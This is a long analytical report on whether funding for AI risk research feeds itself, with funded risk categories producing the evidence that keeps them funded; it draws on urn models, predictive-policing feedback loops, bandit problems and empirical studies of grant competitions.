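# Self-reinforcing attention in AI risk research: do funded risk categories generate the evidence that keeps them funded?

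## The argument and its rivals

Researchers, companies and funders divide their work on the dangers of artificial intelligence into risk categories, such as biological misuse, cyberattack, loss of control over an AI system and concentration of power. Some observers believe that categories that are easy to measure attract research funding, and that the resulting papers and test results then become the reason for more funding, while categories that are hard to measure get little funding, produce little evidence and so stay neglected.

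The loop of self-reinforcing attention, if it exists, is a case of path dependence, meaning a process whose later state depends on its early steps even after the reasons for those steps have gone. But more ordinary causes could produce the same pattern of spending, and the main difficulty is telling these explanations apart.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

The older way of dividing AI risks has two categories, misuse and accident. In misuse, a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by making deepfakes (realistic synthetic video or audio) to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these categories miss a great deal. Both direct attention to the last step before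 the harm, where there is a culprit or a faulty machine, and so suggest remedies aimed at that step.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, without any one system failing or any one person intending it. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack because some of its missiles or submarines would survive a first strike and could hit back. If AI makes it much easier to find those weapons in sensor data, a government that fears losing them has a reason to escalate early in a crisis. War could follow even if every AI system worked as designed and nobody misused one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables arguably pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation (historians still dispute how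 much this mattered). As a rough test, a danger probably has a structural cause if one person behaving better would leave it about the same.

The risk categories overlap. Competitive pressure contributed to the fatal Uber crash of 2018, which at first looked like a simple failure of machine vision. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, separates social pressures that lead to dangerous AI, AI systems that alter society, and feedback between the two, and notes that some researchers regard most AI risks as fundamentally structural. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which uses the term "systemic" risks, also treats the categories as overlapping. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization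 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the literature's categories of catastrophic risk "fairly subjective". A grant to study why competing companies skip safety tests could be counted under accident risk or structural risk, so the measured gap in spending between the two depends partly on who classifies the grants.

Companies, philanthropies and governments fund AI risk research. AI companies test their own models and also pay for outside research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, though that count covers all AI research. Among philanthropies, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance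 Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a pool of 9,439 on generative AI. Governments pay through research grants and through public testing bodies such as the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom.

### The four links

Spelled out, the argument for self-reinforcing attention makes four claims:

1. Money for AI risk research goes to the categories that are easiest to measure.
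2. That money yields evidence.
3. The evidence raises the category's salience (how prominent the risk is in the minds and documents of those who decide what to study, fund or regulate), and salience brings more money.
4. Categories without money yield no evidence, so their salience stays low.

No single work establishes the whole loop. Different authors defend different links, often without considering the others. A passage in the forum post *What areas of AI safety and alignment research are largely…* comes closest to describing it all. It describes a "cycle of underfunding and low visibility" for speculative proposals that lack immediate, measurable results. The passage asserts this cycle rather than demonstrating it, and it concerns unconventional technical ideas more than structural risk.

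The claim about measurable categories has the most support. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, can assess certain misuse risks if the testers put in enough effort. Evaluations can also establish a minimum for a model's abilities, since a model that completes a task is able to do it. They cannot establish a maximum, because a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, and they cannot reliably forecast what later models will do. What companies test is consistent with this claim. According to Chin, leading AI developers' capability assessments typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and sudden loss of control. The weapons category suits testing because, in Chin's analysis, it involves one malicious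 actor and a direct path from the model's help to the harm, with no need to trace knock-on effects. Second-order effects, such as political breakdown after AI has caused mass unemployment, are often neglected.

Companies test what is testable, but this does not show that funders choose categories because they are testable. A commenter in the forum thread *What's the deal with evals* suggests one reason they might. Someone who pays for an evaluation can point to a concrete result, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing tangible and policy work may change no policy. On this view, evaluations have a high evidence yield, meaning many usable results per unit of money. The same commenter suspects that funders also like evaluations because AI companies use them, and funders want to stay on good terms with the companies. The commenter presents these as guesses about other people's motives.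 Ease of measurement can also change. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that computing costs were straining the researchers who evaluate the most advanced models, just as the models' capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If funding does follow measurability, the categories that are now easy to measure should lose some of their advantage.

The claim that funding produces evidence holds much more strongly for some kinds of evidence than for others. Discovered evidence exists because someone paid for a study to produce it. An example is the result of an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Reported evidence arrives without a dedicated study, through incidents, lawsuits or routine statistics. The more a risk category relies on discovered evidence, the more closely the amount of evidence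 it has will follow its budget, whatever the underlying danger.

At least one case offers suggestive support for the step from evidence to salience. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg describe how Anthropic turned on stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4, because it had concluded that it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make bioweapons. An inconclusive evaluation therefore led the company to add safeguards. Showing that a test result also leads to a bigger research budget would require separate evidence.

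Sociologists have a term, "undone science", for what the argument says happens to unfunded categories. *Symposium: Risk, innovation and ignorance production*, in a discussion of reproductive medicine, describes it as research that goes unfunded or ignored although social movements or civil society groups identify it as worth doing. Kilian describes research into the dynamics of structural risk from AI as limited, except on strategic weapons and rapid social change. The forum post *What we're missing* also argues that structural risk consistently gets less attention, and proposes that researchers start by developing metrics for it, which largely concedes the point about measurability. Still, it is too strong to say that unfunded categories have no evidence, because reported evidence can reach a category that nobody funds. Some questions might also yield little evidence however much funding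 they received, in which case a lack of evidence would not indicate neglect.

### The streetlight effect and the Matthew effect

People often describe this argument as the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a lamp because the light is better there. The streetlight effect does not require a feedback loop, since searching under the lamp does not make it brighter. The talk abstract *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments* uses the idea in this static sense. It argues that standard methods put questionnaire-style prompts to a bare language model, when the greater risk comes from AI agents that could carry out the behaviour in question. If someone invented an easy way to measure a neglected risk, attention would move there quickly under the streetlight effect but more slowly under a loop, because the old category would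 keep its literature, specialists and reputation.

One version of the streetlight effect comes closer to the loop. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the streetlight represents data from past work. Several people search for two rounds among projects whose value may be low, medium or high. After the first round, everyone sees the value of every project that anyone tried. Several people can choose the same project without reducing its payoff.

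Suppose five people choose among five projects in each of two rounds and share their results after the first. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. With no data at the start, they spread out, and the chance that at least one of them finds a project worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Each can expect roughly 11 points in total. If they learn at the start that one particular project is worth 5, they can each get a certain 10 by taking it twice. Someone who alone tries an unknown project first can expect only 9, made up of 3 in the first round and 6 in the second, when they can fall back on the known project if the gamble failed. So everyone takes the known project, each gets 10 instead of about 11, and nobody finds a project worth 10. This happens without anyone being irrational or biased, because each person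 ignores how their own exploration, even when it fails, would inform the others. In a laboratory version of the game, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that revealing a medium-value project cut the group's payoffs by 5% and its chance of finding the best outcome by 56%.

The Matthew effect involves feedback, but it applies to people rather than risk categories. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term, from a line in the Gospel of Matthew, for the way eminent scientists get more recognition than unknown ones for similar work, as *The Matthew effect in empirical data* recounts. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* names two mechanisms behind it: high-status people receive kinder evaluations and more resources. A well-known researcher could move from biological misuse to structural risk and keep both advantages, so a strong Matthew effect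 among AI researchers would not by itself keep money in one category.

Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, extended the idea from people to topics, and their study is the closest parallel to the argument about AI. They counted how often chemicals appeared in 119,636 articles from 78 environmental journals between 2000 and 2009. The ten most studied were all metals or metalloids, led by copper and lead, and the ranking of the top twenty hardly changed over the decade. They also compared six substances with a long history of study with thirteen that the US Environmental Protection Agency had singled out as most in need of data. The six had 8,267 links to articles, while the thirteen had 352, of which 242 belonged to a single compound. Per substance, the first group had about fifty times as many links as the second.

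The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency chose the thirteen partly for their lack of data, which made low counts almost certain. The change after the agency published its list in 2006 is better evidence. The thirteen substances together went from 36 links a year before the listing to 39 a year in the three years after it, so the official statement of need had almost no effect, at least in that short time. Grandjean and colleagues attribute this to inertia with ordinary causes: laboratories already own cheap instruments that measure metals, supervisors teach the methods they know, and expert reviewers recommend more work on their favourite substances. However, they did not measure funding, and they accept that people's continuing exposure to the familiar chemicals may explain some of the interest.

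### Three other explanations

Birdwatchers describe a similar loop, in which a report of a very rare bird draws crowds and the extra observers find more rare birds. Americans call this the Patagonia Picnic Table Effect, after a roadside stop in Arizona. *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery* (Laney, Hallman and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 273 such events from ten years of records. Crowds did come, but birders were no more likely to find another rarity during an event than at the same site at other times. Comparing each site with itself matters because very rare birds cluster along the Mexican border and in Florida, so almost any site there would seem to have a loop if compared with a national average.

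The same mistake is possible with AI risks, because the funded risk may be greater. Misuse of biology could kill very large numbers of people, and a funder who thinks this more likely or worse than structural risks will spend more on it and have more results to show. Reported evidence can help distinguish this explanation from path dependence, since it does not depend on research budgets. If ranking the categories by incidents, lawsuits and routine statistics gives roughly the same order as ranking them by funding, then funding probably reflects the size of the risks. If the rankings differ, path dependence becomes more plausible. The test is weaker for unprecedented catastrophes, which leave no incidents to count beforehand, and for structural harms, where a court or statistical office may never record AI as the cause.

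A second possibility is that funders are buying the studies with the highest value of information, meaning how much a study is expected to improve a decision, whichever way its result turns out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model could help someone do damage worth 100, and a safeguard that costs 10 would prevent it. With no further information the sensible choice is to pay the 10, since the expected damage is 20. A study that settles the question makes the safeguard unnecessary four times out of five. The expected cost falls from 10 to 2, and the study is worth up to 8. Now take a structural danger with the same stakes, where the best available study could only shift the estimate to 15% or to 25%. The safeguard is worth buying in both cases, so the study changes no decision and is worth nothing. A funder who worries equally about the two dangers could reasonably put the whole research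 budget into one of them. (The model of Hoelzemann and colleagues is a warning here: choices that are sensible for each funder can still add up to a poor search.)

How spending changes after a study answers its question would distinguish funding based on the value of information from path dependence. A funder seeking valuable information should spend less on that question and move on to whatever remains uncertain. Under path dependence, funding continues because the published result keeps the category visible, even if it was a null result (no statistically significant effect). In practice the two can be hard to separate, since a null result does not prove that there is no effect, and each new AI model reopens the question. It would also help to know how predictable the results were. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that funding agencies like well-studied chemicals partly because the outcome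 is easier to foresee, and a study whose outcome everyone can foresee has little value of information.

Finally, the interest may have come before the evidence and driven both the research and the later money. Biologists had argued for decades about research that could start an epidemic before anyone asked a chatbot about pathogens. People who already had that worry might have paid for the studies and would have kept paying regardless of the results. Money and evidence would then rise together without either causing the other. Dates help a little, since interest that came first must appear before the first results, but a loop could still have taken over later. A better test would compare topics that funders cared about equally at the start, where chance decided which received early money. If the topics that received it go on to attract more money than the others, the early funding itself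 made a difference, as path dependence requires. If they do not, prior interest is the better explanation. But if earlier biosecurity grants helped to create that interest, the loop may only have started sooner, in another field.

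## Mathematical models of attention that feeds on its own findings

Two identical topics can end up with very different amounts of attention by chance if each success makes the next one more likely. The standard model is the Pólya urn, which George Pólya introduced partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. After a second red it is three in four.

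The red share settles at a value between 0 and 1 that differs from one run to the next, so the urn need not end up almost entirely one colour. Economists call this behaviour lock-in. The main theorem in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that the final share is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. After 98 draws, for example, the urn holds 100 balls, and any number of red ones from 1 to 99 has the same probability.

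The outcome depends less on chance when the starting counts are larger. An urn that starts with three red balls and one black has a one-in-eight chance of settling below half red. With thirty red and ten black, the same proportion, the chance is about one in 1,900. Early draws matter much more than late ones, because adding a ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills.

The urn models research funding if the balls are past findings, a draw is a grant, and a new ball is a new finding. The category with more findings is more salient, so it is more likely to win the next grant, which produces another finding. This report makes the analogy; the mathematicians who study urns were not writing about AI risk. How well it holds depends on its assumptions about how funders behave.

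### Patrols that record only the crime they find

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used urn models to study software that decides where to send police patrols. In their simplest model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day the officer goes to one of them at random, with probability proportional to the number of incidents already on record there. Balls in the urn represent recorded incidents, and a new one is added if the officer finds a crime. The other neighbourhood adds nothing to the record that day, however much crime it has. Ensign and colleagues call these records discovered incidents, as opposed to reported incidents, which residents phone in wherever the officer is. The same distinction applies to evidence about AI.

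The model generously assumes that an officer discovers crime at exactly the rate at which it occurs. In research, the equivalent assumption would be that a grant's chance of producing a finding is proportional to the danger in its category. Ensign and colleagues also assume that patrols should be allocated in proportion to crime, so a neighbourhood with 40% of the crime should get 40% of the patrols. Proportional allocation is more debatable for research, where a serious danger may not be worth studying if no feasible study would change a decision.

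If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the model is a slower Pólya urn, since some days add no ball. A's long-run share of the patrols is again a random draw from a Beta distribution set by the starting counts, and the records would not show that the two places are alike. The same path dependence could let a research category that won its first few grants by luck keep a large share for good, even if it is no more dangerous than the others.

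Even a slight difference in the rates changes the outcome. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, all the patrols eventually go to B. Suppose each neighbourhood has ten incidents on record. The next new incident comes from A with probability (10 × 0.10) / (10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.11), or 47.6%, which is below A's 50% share of the records. A's chance of supplying the next incident is below its share at every other split too. When A has 40% of the records, for instance, the chance is 37.7%. A's share therefore keeps falling until it is close to zero, although about 48% of the crime happens there.

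This runaway loop exaggerates a real difference. It is not path-dependent, because B wins from any starting point. If AI risk funding worked this way, the best-funded category would be the one where a grant is most likely to produce a finding, but its share of the funding would be too large.

The theorem describes the limit, which may be very far away. Leaving chance aside, B's findings would have to multiply about 2,000-fold to bring A's share from a half down to a third, so for any realistic number of grants the starting counts would matter more than the difference in rates. The shares shift much faster if old findings expire, because there is then no growing stock of findings to slow the change. In the time that an average finding lasts, the ratio of B's findings to A's grows by a factor of about 1.1, so the two categories go from an equal split to nine to one in B's favor in about 23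 such periods. Tests of AI models go out of date as new models replace old ones, so the version with expiring findings may be closer to AI risk research.

### What reported evidence changes

Ensign and colleagues then add residents' crime reports to the model. These arrive from both neighbourhoods every day, wherever the officer is. The model gives discovered incidents one weight and reported incidents another, and the weights add up to 1.

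Take two risk categories, A and B, with rates of 0.4 and 0.6, so that A truly deserves 40% of the money. Let *w* be the weight on discovered evidence and *x* be A's share of the findings, which is also its share of the grants. In each round A can expect to gain 0.4*wx* from discovery and 0.4(1 − *w*) from reports. B can expect 0.6*w*(1 − *x*) and 0.6(1 − *w*). The shares stop moving when A's fraction of the new findings equals its fraction of the old ones, which gives the equation

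0.2*wx*² − (1 − 0.8*w*)*x* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.

If discovered and reported evidence weigh equally, *w* is 0.5 and the equation simplifies to *x*² − 6*x* + 2 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is 3 − √7, or about 35%. As a check, at that share A gains 0.271 findings a round and B gains 0.494, and 0.271 is 35% of the total. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on discovered evidence | A's long-run share |
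|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 40% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 1 (discovery only) | 0% |

The damage is modest until discovered evidence dominates, then grows quickly. A category whose harms show up in routine records, as some structural harms might in labour statistics, is partly protected from the loop if funders read those records. If they mostly read research papers, the weight on discovered evidence is close to 1 whatever the statistics contain. The bias works against whichever category's studies produce findings less often, so it would favour structural risk if studies of structural risk produced findings more often.

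When the two rates are equal, any reported evidence at all removes the influence of the starting counts in the long run. This follows from a variant called Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle notes that people find the result surprising: even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other, the shares still end up at one half each. But this can happen very slowly. Based on the expected additions, halving the distance from an even split at 1,000 to one requires the number of balls to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, which will never happen. At nine to one, it requires a 32-fold increase. So a very small amount of outside evidence is enough to break the loop in theory, but breaking it in practice takes more.

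Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on drug crime data from Oakland, California, that earlier researchers had assembled. Police had recorded 609 past incidents in the area with the most records and 7 in an area picked at random, a ratio of 87 to one. Estimates based on public health data were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents of drug use a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to one. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would send 61% of them to the first area. When the model used only incidents discovered by police, it eventually sent all patrols there. Giving equal weight to reported incidents reduced the error but did not remove it. The runaway occurred even though each record had a 1% chance of expiring every round.

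### Discounting findings by how often one looked

If patrols go to A 90% of the time, they will discover about nine times as many incidents there as in B even when the two have the same crime rate. To counter the runaway this causes, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Suppose that 100 patrols find crime one time in five in both places. The 90 patrols in A discover 18 incidents and the 10 in B discover 2. After the discarding, each place keeps 1.8 on average, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. Another method is to keep every incident and weight it by the inverse of the patrol rate, so that 18 divided by 0.9 and 2 divided by 0.1 both give 20. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and have long used it when some people are more likely than others to end up in a sample.

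Reported incidents need no discount because they do not depend on where the officer went. With the correction, the simulated Oakland patrols settled at the right shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial policing program, by filtering its input data without changing the program itself. PredPol's uncorrected allocations varied wildly between simulated years, while the corrected ones stayed around the right share but were still noisy.

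For research funding, the correction is to judge a category by its findings per grant instead of its total findings. A funder who saw fifty papers on biological misuse and two on structural risk would ask how many grants had produced each set before drawing conclusions about the dangers. This would remove much of the advantage that a category gets just from past funding. It would be less reliable for a category with very few grants, where one lucky finding would weigh heavily, and it would not help a category with no grants.

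The more serious limit is that a category can yield few findings per grant because it is hard to study. Structural risk might be twice as serious as biological misuse, for example, while a study of it is only a third as likely to detect the danger. If misuse has a seriousness of 1 and a detection rate of 0.6, its grants produce findings at a rate of 0.6. Structural risk, with a seriousness of 2 and a detection rate of 0.2, produces them at a rate of 0.4. The worked example uses these rates. Without the correction or any reported evidence, structural risk ends up with no grants. With the correction it gets 40% of them, but its share would be 67% if grants were proportional to seriousness.

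Reweighting the findings cannot close that gap, because a low count can result from either a small danger or weak studies. Closing it would require a separate estimate of how often studies in each category detect harm that is known to exist. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own setting, where crime reporting varies by area and type of crime. They accept that their remedy may fail if recorded crime rates do not track true ones.

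*Beyond Ads* (2021), which discusses algorithms for public agencies, extends the problem to environmental inspections and suggests a useful test. A harmful loop exists if inspectors visit one facility at the expense of another that pollutes more often. The patrols that all went to the neighbourhood with 11% crime would pass this test, since they at least went to the worse place, but the imaginary funder who gives structural risk 40% after carefully correcting for past grants would fail it.

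### Increasing returns, diminishing returns and null results

In the models so far, a category's chance of winning the next grant is proportional to its number of findings. Funders might not behave like that. The tenth study of whether chatbots help people make pathogens probably changes fewer minds than the first. But once a topic has its own conferences, test suites and trained specialists, each new finding might attract more money than the last.

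Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) analyze both situations in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*. With diminishing returns, where pull grows more slowly than the number of findings, the long-run shares do not depend on the starting counts. Identical categories end up with equal shares. If pull grows with the square root of the number of findings, categories with underlying rates of 0.4 and 0.6 end up with 31% and 69%. The weaker category keeps a substantial share, though less than its underlying rate. Its share shrinks as returns get closer to proportional, falling to only 2% if pull grows with the number of findings to the power 0.9.

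If returns increase strongly enough, one category wins all but a finite number of the grants, and it need not be the one with the higher rate. When pull grows with the square of the number of findings and the initial stock is large, the category with a rate of 0.4 will almost certainly take over if it starts with more than 60% of the findings. Critics of AI risk funding need this version of the argument if they believe that an early start has let a lesser danger permanently crowd out a greater one. Under proportional returns, an early start can delay the category with the higher rate for a very long time, but not forever. Gottfried and Grosskinsky point out that in applications the feedback function is usually hypothetical and can hardly be measured, so the mathematics cannot be used to settle which version applies to AI risk.

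In the urn model, a grant that finds nothing leaves the record unchanged, so a category can never lose salience. But funders could conclude from a null result in a trial of AI help with biology that the danger is smaller than they thought, and a funder seeking information might fund something else after any clear result. In both cases attention would tend to correct itself. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) describes the general pattern, in which shares tend towards equality when success makes a further success less likely.

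Hoelzemann and colleagues' laboratory game offers some support. Showing players a low-value project, unlike a medium-value one, had no significant effect on the group's results, because players avoided it and searched among the others. A disappointing result about a popular AI risk could likewise free researchers to study other risks. The experiment also suggests that competition helps. The streetlight effect weakened when players earned less from following others to a known project, although it persisted under moderate rivalry.

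### Choosing between exploration and exploitation

Null results can also shut down a category that has barely been studied. Bandit problems, named after slot machines, show how this can happen. A gambler faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out and must divide the plays between exploiting the machine with the best record so far and exploring the others. Unlike the urn model, the usual bandit strategies compare average payouts per play, so they account for how often the gambler has tried each machine.

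A gambler who always picks the machine with the best average can get stuck on the worse one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recounts the classic example, in which each of two machines gets one trial play. If the better machine loses and the worse one wins, the better machine's average is zero and the other's will always stay above zero, so the gambler never plays the better machine again. With payout chances of 0.6 and 0.4, this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. A single failed pilot study could end a risk category's funding in the same way, while a well-studied category would easily keep its funding after one more null result.

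More initial data does not reliably solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models a long line of people who each choose once, after seeing every earlier result. As in the laboratory game, they ignore what their own experiments would teach the others. There is a real chance that almost all of them choose the worse option, and pessimism about uncertain options does not help. Optimism does help, if it means valuing each option near the top of the range that the evidence allows. An option with few trials has a wide range, so optimists keep trying it until they have good grounds to stop. Even a small fraction of optimists greatly reduces the losses, though if only one person in ten is an optimist, the early losses from learning are about ten times higher than if everyone were. For AI risk, this suggests that a few funders who deliberately back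 thinly studied categories could help everyone else, provided that they publish what they find and the others take notice.

Researchers who share their results face a similar problem. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a widely used model in which scientists choose between an action that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds slightly more often. They learn from their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. The community tends to reach a consensus, but it may settle on the worse action. The chance of this depends partly on who can see whose results.

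These bandit models assume that the payout is the thing the gambler wants. Research funders observe publications, test scores and expert opinions, not how much danger a study has averted, and exploring more widely will not help much if these are poor guides. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists ran experiments, built simple theories and copied parts of each other's theories. The scientists could judge a theory only against data that the community had already collected, while Louis and Dubova could compare it with the whole simulated world. The scientists consistently overrated their theories. Communities that favoured the most successful-looking theories were good at discarding bad ones, but they explored less and missed better ones. When the scientists adjusted their habits to make their theories look as successful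 as possible, the theories got worse. The simulations concern theories, not risk categories, but funders who judge a field by how well it answers its own questions could make the same mistake.

True risks also change, which makes a long record less useful. Suppose category A rightly has 800 of 1,000 findings, and then a new safeguard reduces its proper share to 20%. Even if every later finding is correctly weighted, A will still have half of the total after another 1,000. Letting old findings expire speeds up the adjustment, but it also speeds up the runaway feedback if nobody corrects for where the funders looked.

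Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* includes changes of this kind in a model of a central research funder. Possible projects lie on a map, with similar projects close together, and the height of each point represents the importance of what the project would discover. Finishing a project uses up its value. A major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and opens up a promising new area elsewhere on the map. Avin compares several ways of choosing projects over fifty simulated years. In one, which resembles peer review, the funder picks the most promising proposals but can judge only those within two steps of past or current work. Another is a lottery among all the proposals.

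On large maps, the lottery produced much more valuable research than simulated peer review. Avin also tried a mixed rule that spent half the money on the best proposals near existing work and gave out the other half by lottery among the rest. The mixed rule still outperformed peer review when reviewers could see four or five steps away. The two-step limit has some empirical basis, since a study of real reviewers found that scores dropped sharply for proposals in which more than 70% of the key terms were new. Still, Avin cautions against basing policy directly on one idealised model.

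The success of the lottery depends partly on who replaces the losing applicants. In Avin's model, researchers who fail to win a grant leave, and newcomers arrive at random points on the map, so a lottery keeps bringing in people with unfamiliar projects. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, considers this unrealistic because most new researchers train in existing laboratories. In Sakamoto's version, researchers leave only after a period without doing any research, and newcomers can resemble the people already there. Combining peer review with a small guaranteed sum for everyone then does better in many situations than combining it with a lottery. In both models, though, it helps to give out some of the money without regard to past results.

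The most detailed recent simulation showed little sign of topics locking in automatically. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to play researchers, reviewers and funding panels. Researchers who narrowly won early grants had no detectable advantage over the next three years. Funding still became much more unequal over ten years in three simulated worlds of 5,000 researchers each. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, rose from about 0.04 to 0.36. About half the researchers ran out of money and left, but all 53 research directions still had active researchers at the end.

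Diversity did depend on how the researchers behaved. Worlds full of researchers who stuck to familiar topics ended with an average of 8.5 fewer active directions than worlds where most researchers often moved into neighbouring topics. Only 41% of the researchers who moved furthest were still active after ten years, compared with about 53% of the others. A funder who wants researchers to leave a crowded AI risk category may therefore have to support them for longer than a single grant.

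These results count against the idea that competition for grants always narrows research, but they are weaker evidence about the feedback loop. Panels in the simulation judge individual applicants, partly on their track records, and normally fund a fixed fraction of applications. The argument about AI risk depends on a topic getting a bigger budget because earlier work on it produced more findings, which does not happen in the simulation.

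## Evidence from grants and gene research in other sciences

Older sciences have decades of records on grants and papers, which researchers can use to test the assumptions of the urn models. The cleanest tests concern individual scientists. Studies of whole topics bear more directly on AI risk but are harder to interpret.

### Scientists just above and below a funding line

Scientists who win one grant are more likely to win another, but this may only mean that good scientists keep winning. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) separated the effect of the grant from the effect of ability. The main Dutch research funder scores applications from people who have recently finished a doctorate, and gives an early-career grant of €250,000 only to those above a cut-off. The study compared the last few winners with the first few losers, a method called regression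 discontinuity design. These applicants have almost the same scores, so luck largely decides who gets the grant. If their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause.

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money from four large Dutch and European competitions as the narrow losers did, not counting the first grant. The gap was about €40,000 per person after four years and €180,000 after eight. Applicants ranked next to each other elsewhere, with no funding line between them, did not differ significantly in later funding, so small differences in ability probably do not explain the gap. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

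Bol and colleagues found two causes. One is that losers stopped trying: 40% of the narrow losers applied for the next, mid-career grant, against 59% of the narrow winners, and the difference did not come from losers leaving academia or moving abroad. The other is that winners did better when they applied. In all, 10% of the narrow losers and 26% of the narrow winners got a mid-career grant, which works out at a success rate of 25% per losing applicant and 44% per winning one. If the winners had applied as often as they did but succeeded at the losers' rate, about 15% of them would have won. So the extra applications account for roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points, and the better success rate for the rest. (This split is rough, because the losers who tried again may differ from those who gave up.)

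The winners' use of the money does not seem to explain their later success, since their publications and citations did not jump relative to the losers'. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as a mark of quality, or it may have given the winners time to write better proposals. This differs from the loop proposed for AI risk because one grant led to more funding without first producing more evidence, at least as measured by publications and citations.

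Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found much the same in Britain. They followed 814 finalists for the Medical Research Council's early-career awards between 2006 and 2016, about half of whom won. The winners later had about 0.6 standard deviations more research income, but did not publish significantly more papers or receive significantly more citations overall. However, women who won were cited more than women who lost, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while there was no significant difference among men. The researchers suggest that maternity provision, protected time and mentoring may help explain this.

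The British design is weaker than the Dutch one because the winners may have had better proposals, even after Stavropoulou and Viney weighted the two groups to match on age, earlier income, publication record and other recorded characteristics. But other studies also found little or no effect on output. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian grants in medicine made no difference to the number of papers, citations or completed doctorates. Stavropoulou and Viney also cite earlier work on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one more publication over five years.

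These results cast some doubt on the claim that funding yields evidence, but they may not apply to the choice between topics. An unsuccessful applicant can often do similar research with other funding, so choosing one scientist over another may change the literature very little. But a grant for a topic that nobody else funds could produce studies that would not otherwise exist.

One can also argue that scientists who keep winning grants mostly deserve them. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, accept that real differences in quality should produce some concentration of grants. They suspect that the actual concentration goes further, partly because reviewers are poor at judging proposals near the funding line. One reanalysis of NIH grants found that review scores could identify the top 2% of proposals but contained almost no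 information about the later results of those ranked between 2% and 20%. The usual funding line falls between 10% and 20%.

### Which university departments win twice

Heinze, Habicht and colleagues (2025), in *Field size as a predictor of “excellence”*, studied which subjects within universities, such as chemistry at one particular university, won funding from Germany's Excellence Initiative. The initiative paid for graduate schools and research clusters in two phases, from 2006 to 2011 and from 2012 to 2017, and its stated criterion was the scientific quality of the proposals. In the first phase, subjects with more professors and more grant income were more likely to win. In the second phase, earlier success mattered far more than anything else they measured. Of the 102 subjects with funding in the first phase, 91 had it again in the second, compared with 33 of the 2,248 subjects without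 first-phase funding.

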